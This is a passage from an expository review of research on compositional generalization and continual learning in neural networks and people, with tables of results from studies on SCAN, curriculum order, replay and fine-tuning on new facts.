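| COGS | 81.12% | 83.90% | 82.88% | 82.09% | 83.23% | 83.15% |
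| CFQ, average of three hard splits | 81.10% | 83.08% | 83.90% | 78.72% | 80.50% | 80.78% |

On CFQ's hard splits, small networks without pretraining scored below 19%, whereas both pretrained models scored about 80% after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning then added only two or three percentage points. It helped most on SCAN's length split, where it almost doubled Llama's score.

That gain is less impressive because reinforcement learning mainly made the right answer the most probable one and hardly increased the number of commands the model could solve. When Fu and Liu let Llama try each command ten times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, it solved 23.77% after ordinary training and 24.39% after training with the composite reward. Accuracy also fell steadily with length, and the advantage of reinforcement learning was largest for commands that need 24 to 26 actions,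 just above the training limit of 22.

Fu and Liu also examined the models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. After ordinary training, these answers contained more fragments common in the training data, which suggests that the models were falling back on familiar patterns. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency.

Reinforcement learning helped a model generalize further in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved nearly 70% of those with five and around 40% of those with six. This scoring is more lenient than the usual exact-match accuracy because it counts a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. Countdown may also be easier to extend because a solver can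 check its result against the target, whereas a SCAN command gives no target to check against.

Systems with a more specialized design still do better on SCAN and COGS. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, which was trained on randomly generated grammars and not on SCAN itself. It scored 99.59% on SCAN overall and was nearly perfect on every split, including length. Giving an ordinary transformer a library of SCAN's general patterns in its input helped little on the length split and hurt on the splits that test single words, because the transformer had not been trained to use the library.

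The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), which combines phrases by the operations of a formal grammar, got every sentence right in all 18 lexical types of COGS. By the paper's own measure, in a single run, it failed on only one of the three structural types, scoring 0% on sentences where a phrase like "on the table" modifies the subject. It had never learned to attach such a phrase before the verb.

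## The order of practice in people and in networks

An MLC network receives all its study examples at once, but a person, or a language model in further training, sees them one after another, so the order of the examples can matter. Practice can be blocked, where the learner finishes the examples of one rule before starting the next, or interleaved, where the examples of all the rules are mixed together. Lake and colleagues used blocked practice in the coloured-circle experiment but did not compare it with interleaved practice.

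### A map that people complete from nine cues

*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) made this comparison. Participants dragged a picture of a pirate to a hidden spot in a circular arena, using a coloured shape as the cue to its location. Five colours and five shapes gave 25 cues. In a grid version, colour determined the column and shape the row, or the other way round. In a polar version, one feature determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle. Nobody explained these rules. In each of 14 rounds, participants practised nine cues with feedback and then responded to the other 16 without it.

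The nine practice cues made up one row and one column of the grid, such as every shape in red and a crab in every colour. They are enough to work out the rest. For example, the blue crab gives the column for blue and the red star gives the row for stars, so the blue star belongs where that column and row cross. In each round, the blocked group practised either the row or the column first and then the other, while the interleaved group saw the same nine cues in random order.

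Dekker and colleagues counted participants as generalizers if their answers to the new cues in the second half of the experiment fitted the correct positions better than random placement would. The table also includes two kinds of neural network trained on the same schedule.

| Map and order of practice | People | Plain networks | Networks with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, blocked | 47 of 58 | 1 of 58 | 47 of 58 |
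| Grid, interleaved | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Polar, blocked | 57 of 62 | 13 of 62 | 52 of 62 |
| Polar, interleaved | 48 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

On the grid, 81% of people generalized after blocked practice and 60% after interleaved practice. On the polar map, the difference in how many people generalized could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but a finer measure based on each answer favoured blocking on both maps. Dekker and colleagues excluded 127 of their 605 participants for failing to learn the practice cues. This probably doesn't explain blocking's advantage on the grid, since they excluded almost the same number from each group.

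Generalization also depends on which cues people practise. In another experiment, about three quarters of the people who practised the middle row and column of the grid generalized, but only 21 of the 61 who practised its two diagonals did. The colour and the shape both change with every cue along a diagonal, so people can't easily tell which of them determines the column.

The plain networks learned the nine practice cues, but many different mappings fit those cues and only one is also correct for the rest. Dekker and colleagues therefore added gates to the connections. A gate opens when an input feature and a direction of movement repeatedly change together in nearby trials. While a network practises the red shapes, only the shape and the row change, so the gate between them opens and the gate between shape and column stays shut. These networks generalized about as often as people. Blocking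 improved the networks' average score on both maps but did not significantly change how many of them generalized.

If people also learn one dimension at a time, some should go through a stage in which they know the rows but not the columns. An account with such a stage best fitted the answers of 38% of participants. But this pattern was no more common after blocked practice, so it does not show that blocking works by separating the dimensions. People may also learn from what stays the same between trials, and Dekker and colleagues note that their task cannot distinguish this from learning from what changes.

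Other experiments also found that people benefit from learning parts separately. Mi and Summerfield (2026) found in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* that practising one cue at a time improved later performance on trials with several cues. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people who learned part of a rule first gave the intended answer to new items 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for people who saw the material in the opposite order.

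### One network that learns in two ways

In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) turned the grid task into text. The cue is a coloured animal, such as "blue alligator", and the answer is a pair of coordinates, such as 3 and 2. As in the original, the learner sees nine of the 25 pairs and has to work out the other 16.

The first networks were small transformers trained on one grid at a time from random starting weights, so they could learn only by changing their weights. After interleaved training they got all nine study pairs right, but after blocked training they got 44.6% right, or about four of the nine. Learning the second group had overwritten what they learned from the first. They did poorly on new pairs after either order.

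Next, Russin and colleagues meta-trained transformers on 12,000 versions of the task. For each version, they shuffled the order of the colours and animals along the two axes and chose at random which feature determined which coordinate. In every version, one feature determined each coordinate and the study pairs came in blocks. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks the nine study pairs of an unfamiliar grid as input.

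They also tested a grid rotated by 45 degrees, so that a change of colour or animal alters both coordinates. The table gives the exact figures from *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), a preprint of the same work.

| Learner | Grid | Tested on | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, learning in its weights | ordinary | study pairs | 44.6% | 100% |
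| Meta-trained network, weights frozen | ordinary | new pairs | 100% | 23.3% |
| Meta-trained network, weights frozen | rotated | new pairs | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Meta-trained network, after further weight changes | rotated | study pairs | 63.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2, examples in the prompt | ordinary | new pairs | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt | ordinary | new pairs | 96.3% | 78.8% |

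When the meta-trained network learned in context, it did better with blocked examples, as people did. The gap between blocked and interleaved examples was far larger for the network, though the measures differ, since the human figures are based on counting people and the network's on counting correct answers. On the rotated grid, in-context learning failed in both orders, so the network had to learn by changing its weights, and interleaving worked better.

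This reversal resembles an earlier finding about how people learn to categorize objects. People learned better from blocked examples when a simple rule on one feature defined the categories, and from interleaved examples when they had to weigh two features together. Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects with a version of that task. But nobody had tested people on the rotated grid, so the interleaving advantage there is a prediction for them.

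### Why the best order depends on where learning happens

In-context and in-weight learning interact because gradient descent changes the weights in response to errors. A meta-trained network that continues to train on a new grid works as follows:

1. The network reads the study pairs in its input and predicts an answer.
2. If it has worked out the rule from the input, the answer is right, the loss is small and the weights barely change. Earlier learning survives.
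3. If it has not, the loss is large and the weights change a lot. When the training questions come in blocks, changes made for the second group undo some of those made for the first.

Russin and colleagues tested this account by separately varying the order of the examples in the input and the order of the training questions that drive the weight changes, which usually go together. On the ordinary grid, the network generalized well whenever the examples in its input were blocked, even if the training questions were mixed. Forgetting occurred only when in-context learning failed and the training questions were blocked.

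Forgetting can occur even when the two groups do not contradict each other. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Skill A requires w₁ = 1 and skill B requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the weights 1 and −1 satisfy both. Training on A alone gives 1 and 0. Gradient descent on B then lowers both weights equally to 0.5 and −0.5, so A's output is 0.5 instead of 1. A second round of A and then B gives 0.75 and −0.75, and each further round halves the remaining error. Mixed training moves towards 1 and −1 without such a setback.

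Examples in the input avoid this kind of damage because the row examples stay there while the network reads the column examples. This explains why blocking does no harm in context, but not why it helps. Blocking helps the meta-trained network because every training task had blocked examples, so the network had no practice with mixed orders. When Russin and colleagues instead meta-trained networks on rotated grids, the pattern reversed, with a blocking advantage on rotated grids and poor in-context learning on ordinary ones. The "simple" rules were therefore easy for the network only because it had practised them.

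Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had no such training, and they still did better with blocked examples. Russin and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from ordinary text, because writers tend to put related points next to each other. The evidence is stronger for Llama 2, since the GPT-3.5 result comes from 80 answers per order and could be due to chance.

### Fine-tuning on one skill after another

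Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on new data by changing its weights. The account above predicts that a model fine-tuned on skill A and then on skill B will lose some of A, and that it will lose less if the two are mixed. Because of the cost, Russin and colleagues did not fine-tune their language models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a close test in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, using pairs of mathematical skills such as algebra and geometry. For a model with 7 billion weights, mixing beat blocking in 17 of 18 comparisons. The gain in accuracy was 4.8 percentage points summed over the two skills, or an average of about 2.4 points per skill. Roughly three quarters of it came from the skill that blocked training had taught first. This supports the prediction, although the forgetting is mild, perhaps because the skills have a lot in common.

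Which skill came first mattered less. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, but when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, it shrank to 1.0 and then reversed to −1.5. Someone who tries many orders and keeps the best may therefore be choosing one that did well by chance.

Blocking can do much more harm when the sources differ more. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) compares shuffling 4,000 batches of text in eight languages with presenting the same batches in blocks of 100 from a single language. With one training algorithm, the final loss was 4.40 (a perplexity of about 82) for shuffled training and 5.47 (about 237) for blocked training, although the blocked training went through all the languages five times. Both losses are high, so the models were still at an early stage of learning, and the gap may be smaller for a capable model.

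The account also predicts that including worked examples in fine-tuning prompts would protect older skills, because a model that can use the examples makes fewer errors and changes its weights less. The model would also store less of the new skill. Russin and colleagues found this trade-off when they randomly hid study examples from their small networks. The more examples they hid, the worse the networks generalized in context and the more errors they made, but the better they later remembered the study pairs when tested without any examples in the input. People similarly remember simple associations better when they learned them under a heavier memory load.

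Information in the input can also prevent one lesson from displacing another. Chen and colleagues split a set of mathematics problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Blocked training shifted the model towards one format by 27 percentage points compared with mixed training, but hardly changed its ability to solve the problems. When the training inputs stated which format to use, the order no longer had a noticeable effect.

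### How far the parallel goes

Russin and colleagues' transformers were small, with 12 layers and 64 numbers to represent each symbol. Their meta-training tasks also had the same structure as the test. Five colours and five animals, in any order and with colours on either axis, allow only 28,800 different grids, and meta-training used 12,000 tasks drawn from these. The test grids were new but differed from the practised ones only in which symbol went where. The perfect score on blocked examples also partly reflects selection, because Russin and colleagues dropped networks that scored below 90% in context after meta-training. The reported totals imply that only three of ten remained. Their result shows that one network can produce both human patterns, but it doesn't show that people acquired them through similar practice.

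Order also affects in-context learning in ways other than blocking. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reordering the examples in a prompt changed performance about as much as replacing them with different examples, both in models with up to 27 billion weights and in GPT-5. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged but shifted the results for individual prompts, partly because the model gave later examples more weight. Examples in a prompt can thus lose influence without being overwritten. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), accuracy on a task that combined two skills depended strongly on whether the examples were grouped by skill and on the order of the groups.

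People overwrite rules too, which limits the contrast between forgetful networks and people who benefit from blocked practice. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught 305 people where six plants belonged on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed angle, such as 120 degrees clockwise, linked the two seasons for every plant. People then learned six new plants, in some groups with a different angle, and finally returned to the first six. People whose second angle differed from the first by only 30 degrees started better on the new plants than people whose angles differed by 180 degrees, but they later wrongly applied the new angle to the old plants more often. Simple networks trained on the same sequences showed the same pattern more strongly.

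Some participants used one rule for all the plants, while others learned each plant separately. Those who used a rule were better at placing a plant whose winter position they had never seen, but they also had more interference from the second rule. In Russin and colleagues' networks, working out a rule in context protects earlier learning, whereas the people who generalized better also forgot more.

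## Learning the parts one after another

Continual learning is especially hard when the goal is systematic generalization, because a new combination may need one part from an early lesson and another from a late one. The network has to keep both parts in a form it can still combine.

### Two inferences and their nine combinations

*Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (Fu and Frank, 2024) tested this with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The test items combine two simpler inferences.

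One inference depends on a verb. If a man manages to catch his dog, he catches it. If he fails to, he doesn't, and if he tries to, he may or may not catch it. Fu and Frank chose 21 verbs of these three kinds. The other inference depends on how two plain sentences are related. "A man catches his dog" entails "A man catches his pet", because a dog is a pet. Fu and Frank took 2,130 sentence pairs from an existing collection, including entailed, neutral and contradictory ones.

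Chaining the two gives items like "A man tries to catch his dog" followed by "A man catches his pet". The answer is neutral, since trying leaves the outcome open. There are nine possible combinations:

| Verb | The sentence pair is an entailment | The sentence pair is neutral | The sentence pair is a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("manages to") | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
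| Neutral ("tries to") | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Negative ("fails to") | contradiction | neutral | entailment |

The bottom row does not follow by strict logic, because a man who fails to catch his dog might still catch another pet, such as his cat. But most readers would take both sentences to describe the same event, and two annotators who labelled 200 of the items agreed with the rules more than 90% of the time.

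Fu and Frank withheld one combination at a time, trained on the other eight, and averaged the results over all nine. They used RoBERTa-Large, a transformer with 355 million weights, already trained on ordinary text. The network also learned to judge the two simple inferences separately. For continual learning, they split the training into two stages of 3,200 examples. The verb stage used many verbs and few sentence pairs, and the sentence stage did the reverse. Each stage also included combined inferences made from its own material.

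When all the data were mixed, the network judged 99.96% of the verbs and 94.36% of the sentence pairs correctly, but only 46.67% of the new combinations. When it was trained in stages, it scored 39.40% on new combinations with the verb stage first and 37.36% with the sentence stage first. The network had forgotten part of what it learned in the first stage, because weight changes made in a later stage undo some of those made in an earlier one. With the verb stage first, it judged every verb correctly after that stage, but only 80.72% of them after the sentence stage. In the other order, accuracy on sentence pairs fell from 93.94% to 71.15%.

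The mixed-data score, which Fu and Frank call decent, is weak even for a task with three possible answers. Five of the nine combinations have the answer "neutral", so always giving that answer would score 55.6%. The network did best on the three combinations with neutral verbs, where the verb alone determines the answer, averaging 85.74%. On the four combinations whose answer is not neutral, it scored between 13.91% and 19.50%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing.

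The test's design explains how a network can do worse than guessing. Suppose the withheld combination is a positive verb with an entailing sentence pair, for which the answer is "entailment". In the remaining data, positive verbs and entailing sentence pairs each appear only with the answers "neutral" and "contradiction", so the network has never seen the correct answer with either part. The same is true of the other three combinations whose answer is not neutral. A network that relies on similarity to its training data will therefore avoid the right answer, but one that has learned that positive verbs don't change the judgement about the sentence pair will find it. The network failed this test even when it was trained on all the training data at once.

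### Replay, gradient projection and distillation

Fu and Frank then tried three remedies for forgetting, each of which stores 100 examples from the first stage for use in the second.

Replay mixes the stored examples into the new training batches. Fu and Frank compared three ways of choosing them, including one that picks the examples the network is most likely to forget, and found little difference.

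A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, uses the stored examples only to check each update. It computes the gradient g on the new batch and the gradient g′ on stored examples. If the two conflict, which means that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of g:

g_new = g − (g·g′ / g′·g′) g′

Suppose a network has two weights, with g = (2, −1) and g′ = (0, 1). A step based on the new batch alone would lower the first weight and raise the second, while a step based on the stored examples would lower the second. The dot product is −1, so g_new is (2, 0). The update then lowers the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, and the loss on the stored examples stays the same for a small enough step.

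Distillation adds a penalty when the network's output probabilities for the stored examples move away from those it gave after the first stage. This preserves the network's earlier behaviour, including how confident it was.

The table gives accuracy on the first lesson and on new combinations at the end of training. The replay row is for the version that gives every example the same chance of being stored.

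| Training | Verbs first: verbs | Verbs first: new combinations | Sentences first: sentence pairs | Sentences first: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 80.72% | 39.40% | 71.15% | 37.36% |
| A-GEM | 99.86% | 42.10% | 81.70% | 41.60% |
| Distillation | 99.80% | 42.37% | 82.69% | 41.78% |
| Replay | 99.89% | 44.89% | 87.43% | 42.34% |
| All data mixed | 99.96% | 46.67% | 94.36% | 46.67% |

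Replay did best, and when the verbs came first it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy on new combinations that was lost in sequential training. It did so by restoring the network's accuracy on the simple inferences. Fu and Frank checked for each test item whether the network had judged both simple inferences correctly. After sequential training, it got both the parts and the combination wrong on 13.89% of items, and replay cut this to 0.73%. But even with replay, the network got the parts right and the combination wrong on 54.38% of items, compared with 52.41% after mixed training.

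### Which lesson should come first

Starting with the verbs worked better with every remedy. Fu and Frank attribute this to the network being less likely to forget easy tasks. They say the verbs are easier to learn because the network only has to sort a few words into three classes.

They also added a third stage that contained only combined inferences, grouped by the kind of verb. Ordering the groups from easy to hard (neutral, then positive, then negative verbs) gave 48.22%, and the reverse order gave 46.06%. A stricter schedule, which taught all the simple inferences before any combined ones, gave 45.45% with the easy-to-hard order. It therefore seems useful to train on combined inferences while the model is still learning the simple ones.

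Fu and Frank's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that continual learning can improve compositional generalization if the order suits the task. Mixed training with the same extra data scored 48.64%, slightly above the best sequence. Replay and a good order recovered most of the accuracy lost by learning in sequence, but neither raised it above that of mixed training. The ranking by difficulty also came from the network's accuracy on the withheld combinations, which a teacher would not know in advance.

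The findings do not seem to depend on words the network knew from pretraining. When Fu and Frank replaced the verbs and other important words with invented ones, so that "manage" became "blicke", the network scored 39.34% after mixed training and 36.62% or 33.91% after sequential training, depending on the order. A larger model helped only a little. Llama-2, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023, scored 49.51% on new combinations after mixed training, and 44.39% and 42.63% after the two sequences. It had about twenty times as many weights as RoBERTa-Large but still did worse than a program that always answers "neutral". Much stronger models now exist, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

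### Adding words without disturbing the grammar

A network could also avoid forgetting by storing new words separately from the grammar. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Language Continual Learning*, did this for SCAN. They started from the network in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, which represents every word with two vectors, one for its grammatical role and one for its meaning. It handles "jump twice" as follows:

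1. A recurrent network reads only the grammar vectors and decides which input word each output position should draw on. For "jump twice", both positions should draw on "jump".
2. For each position, the network retrieves the meaning vector of the chosen word.
3. A single layer turns this vector into an action, which gives JUMP JUMP.

If the grammar vectors also carried meanings, the network could memorize whole commands again. To discourage this, training adds noise to both vectors and penalizes large values, which limits how much information each can hold. The grammar vectors are also small, with 8 numbers each, compared with 64 for the meaning vectors.

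To teach the network a new verb, Li and colleagues added vectors for the word and its action and trained only those vectors, using a single example such as "jump" paired with JUMP. Because the older weights stayed fixed, learning the verb could not change how "twice" or "around" worked.

The network first learned from 6,601 commands with "walk", "look" and "run". It then went through 100 stages, each with one new verb and no access to earlier data. Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary recurrent network, with the same two-vector network without fixed weights, and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard continual-learning method that penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

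| Method | New verb in longer commands, stage 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 100 | Original commands, stage 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary network with EWC | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Two vectors | 98.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 85.5% | 47.4% |
| Two vectors, older weights fixed | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |

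Separating grammar from meaning produced the generalization, since the two-vector network could use the first new verb almost perfectly without any protection against forgetting. Keeping the older weights fixed then preserved this ability through later stages. EWC could not do the same for the ordinary network, because that network never learned to combine new verbs.

Accuracy on the original commands fell even though the weights behind them could not change. This is probably because each new action becomes another possible answer, and its vector can end up so close to an old one that the network confuses the two. Li and colleagues found that new vectors moved into unused space until about stage 50 and then crowded in among the existing ones, which fits this explanation. The scores at stage 100 had standard deviations of 15 to 22 points across runs.

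The method assumes that the network has learned the whole grammar in the first stage. The network can later add "skip" or "crawl", but not a word like "thrice", which needs a new rule. The method also needs a close match between single words and single outputs, which real language often lacks. In a small translation test, Li and colleagues added one English word and its French equivalent at a time in sentences such as "I am ..." with "je suis ...". Their network translated 62.5% of other sentences with the new word correctly at every stage, while the other methods ended at 0%. The same score in every run suggests that the network always succeeded on the same five of eight sentence patterns and never on the other three. Fixing the weights would then have preserved these gaps along with the rest of its grammar.

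### When there are too many combinations to store

Replay is harder to use when the parts combine in many ways. In *Visually Grounded Continual Learning of Compositional Phrases*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2020) trained networks to fill in a phrase, such as "red apples", that was hidden in a photograph's caption. Each object became common in the data for a while and then faded out, so a network might see many apples early on and few later. The language networks had no pretraining, and in the continual-learning versions they went through the data once.

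The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of one of the two networks at the end of training, converted from the logarithms in the paper. The first dataset has about 640,000 training examples and 80 kinds of object, and the second has about 456,000 examples and 1,000 kinds.

| Training | 80 kinds of object | 1,000 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data, no remedy | 154 | 296 |
| A-GEM, 10,000 stored examples | 26 | 81 |
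| Replay, 1,000 stored examples | 28 | 151 |
| Replay, 10,000 stored examples | 11 | 33 |
| Mixed data, one pass | 5 | 13 |
| Mixed data, several passes | 4 | 8 |

Replay reduced perplexity a great deal on this task, so Jin and colleagues are too harsh on it when they conclude that continual learning methods bring little or no improvement. But even with 10,000 stored examples, about 2% of the data, perplexity remained more than twice as high as after one pass through mixed data. More refined methods of choosing examples to replay, which help in image classification, gave no consistent gain over plain replay. In image classification, a few stored examples of each class are often enough, but a small memory cannot hold examples of every noun with every verb and adjective.

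How much the network forgot also depended on the word. After dogs became rare in the data, its predictions of "black" in "black dog" got only a little worse, while those of "big" in "big dog" got much worse. Perhaps this is because what counts as big depends on the object, so later learning about big buses also changes what the network has learned about big dogs.

Jin and colleagues also withheld 24 pairs of words, such as "black cat", from training on the first dataset. All the methods did worse on these pairs than on familiar pairs made of the same words. Mixed training did worse on the withheld pairs with several passes than with one, probably because the extra passes fitted the network more closely to the pairs it had seen.

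A network can also generate examples of earlier combinations when it cannot store them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Composition-Incremental Learning for Compositional Generalization*, used this approach to recognize pairs such as "ancient castle" in photographs. They first showed that adding new pairs to the training data improved accuracy on unseen pairs much more than adding pictures of existing pairs. They then divided the pairs into five stages that share the same attributes and objects. "Ancient" might describe buildings in one stage and outdated computers in the next, so the network can easily lose the word's general meaning.

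During each stage, an additional network learns to generate a picture's internal representation from the name of a pair. In later stages, it generates representations of earlier pairs, and the recognition model trains on these together with the new pictures. A form of distillation keeps the recognition model's predictions for earlier pairs stable. The recognition models, CSP and Troika, are built on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. The table gives their best accuracy on unseen pairs after the last stage, for two datasets.

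| Training | MIT-States, CSP | MIT-States, Troika | C-GQA, CSP | C-GQA, Troika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 46.10% | 41.02% | 25.18% | 23.95% |
| Stages in sequence, no remedy | 39.78% | 36.84% | 15.39% | 22.73% |
| A-GEM | 45.71% | 39.54% | 17.66% | 23.51% |
| EWC | 48.35% | 41.39% | 24.48% | 26.05% |
| Generated examples and distillation | 49.11% | 42.60% | 27.54% | 29.55% |
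| All stages mixed | 49.61% | 47.47% | 27.80% | 34.18% |

Training in sequence without a remedy left the models worse at recognizing unseen pairs than CLIP was before this training. With generated examples, CSP came within about half a point of mixed training on both datasets, but Troika stayed almost five points behind. As in Fu and Frank's experiments, no sequential method did better than mixed training.

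### Parts that a network can switch on and off

Other recent methods divide a network into reusable parts and learn which of them each task needs. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (Njupoun, Richards and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, which combines continual learning with meta-learning. Each layer of the network has several parallel subnetworks, and a number called a gain multiplies the output of every unit in each of them. For each task, an inner step computes the gains from a few study examples while the weights stay fixed. An outer step then holds the gains fixed and adjusts the weights on queries.

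The inner step does not need gradient descent, because a formula gives each gain directly:

gain = sign(b) · max(|b| − α, 0) / a

Here b measures how well the unit's output matches the part of the layer's target activity that the other subnetworks do not account for, a is the unit's average squared output, and α is a threshold. If a is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a unit with b = 0.3 gets a gain of 0.4, and a unit with b = 0.08 gets a gain of exactly 0. A unit with zero gain has no effect on the answer, and its weights do not change when the network learns the task, which protects earlier skills that depend on the unit.

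Njupoun and colleagues trained the network on a sequence of tasks, such as telling the handwritten digits 3 and 4 apart, and then 5 and 6. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on new pairings, such as 3 and 6, using 64 labelled examples to compute only new gains. The network scored 95.6% on new pairings of digits and 89.5% on new pairings of classes from a set of small photographs. On the digit tasks it had already learned, it averaged 97.8%, compared with 30.1% after ordinary training in sequence and 45.6% with EWC. Related tasks also ended up with similar gains, which suggests that the network reuses its parts. But the test is easier than "jump twice", because the network receives labelled examples of the new pairing before it answers.

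*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) uses two separate systems to learn simple laboratory tasks from neuroscience. In these tasks, the learner sees a direction and must respond towards it or away from it, sometimes after a delay. Each task is a sequence of phases, such as waiting, seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. The "what" system is a probabilistic model that learns these phases from the data and infers which one is under way. The "how" system is a small recurrent network with a separate set of weights for each phase. At each moment, it mixes these sets in proportion to the probability that the "what" system assigns to each phase.

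Shan and colleagues tested the learner on a new combination of phases. It had practised remembering a direction and responding towards it, and responding in the opposite direction without a memory phase. The new task was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite direction. They fixed the recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn the new sequence of phases. The learner reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials, while three other methods that continued to train their whole networks reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials. Practice on one task could also improve performance on an earlier task with the same phases, which continual learning methods rarely achieve.

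Like the modular model of Bakermans and colleagues, this system works only if it can tell the parts apart. The "what" system cannot distinguish two phases that look the same from the outside, so it merged waiting with remembering. None of these recent methods has yet been shown to work for language. Njupoun and colleagues, and Li, Wu and colleagues, tested theirs on still images, and Shan and colleagues used small recurrent networks on short simulated tasks.

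### Facts that a model can state but not use

Researchers have mostly used facts to study how language models combine old and new knowledge. A model that has learned that Thierry is Zinedine's closest friend and when Thierry was born should be able to answer "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The question doesn't name Thierry, so the model has to supply that link itself. These experiments require an immediate answer, because a model allowed to write "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry" first can split the question into two easy ones.

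Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, built a controlled version of this problem. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six facts such as a birthday and a university. They trained small transformers from scratch on short biographies and then on questions. The transformers answered about 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1% of the two-step questions. A transformer with six times as many weights did no better.

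They then added statements that combine two facts to the pretraining text, but only for some of the people. Statements that leave out the linking person, like the example about Zinedine's friend, raised accuracy on two-step questions to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and to 71% when written in a compact database format. A mixture of formats reached 76%. These questions were about people who had combined statements but whom the later question training had not covered. For people without combined statements, accuracy stayed at 1–2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Accuracy on three-step questions also stayed at that level, even for people with combined statements.

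Karmim and colleagues conclude that a network must be pretrained on combined statements about people before it can answer such questions about them. They suspect that the networks learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. The failure on three steps supports this. A network may even have stored "the birthday of Zinedine's friend" as one more fact about Zinedine. However, the networks were small, and Karmim and colleagues did not try other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on whole answers.

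Large pretrained models can do more with the knowledge they already have, but they also have trouble using new facts. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on altered facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's head of state or answered "Japan". The table gives accuracy on 213 such questions. The first row is for the same questions about the original facts, and the third adds practice questions written by another language model.

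| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning questions | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Shi traced the failure to where fine-tuning stores the new fact. To find the head of state, the model starts using its representation of the country in the middle layers. Fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output, so the model learns to produce the word "Japan", but the middle layers still represent the old country. Shi tested this by copying the model's internal state for "Japan" from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", into the right point in the question. In fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models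 from 21–28% to about 54%. The second step of the reasoning therefore still worked, but it had the wrong input.

Shi's method adds this requirement to fine-tuning. Let h be the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan". The additional loss is the squared distance between them, relative to the size of e:

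L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Another term keeps the internal states for other people's countries unchanged. Although the method uses no two-step questions in training, it raised the models' accuracy above what they had with their own knowledge. It also raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights from 38% to 78%, so the weakness after ordinary fine-tuning was not limited to the smallest models.

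Shi's results are compatible with those of Karmim and colleagues if the linking part is the one that needs varied experience, even though Shi's models could combine facts without having seen the combinations. Shi also tested fictional people who could not have appeared in pretraining. Each was linked to a real place or thing, and the questions were about that place or thing. Llama-3 answered 17% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with Shi's method, compared with 67% when the question named the link directly. A real link such as Japan or a famous bridge occurs in many combinations in a large model's pretraining text, whereas the linking person in Karmim and colleagues' experiment was often as isolated as the person in the question. This explanation would also fit the SCAN results, where "jump" worked in new commands only once the network represented it like other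 verbs.

Fine-tuning a model on one fact can also make it lose related ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 still correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation, such as citizenship, for other people or things. Shi's method raised this to 66%, and it kept 92% of unrelated facts, against 83% for ordinary fine-tuning. Even with Shi's method, a model that keeps learning would lose more related facts with every update.
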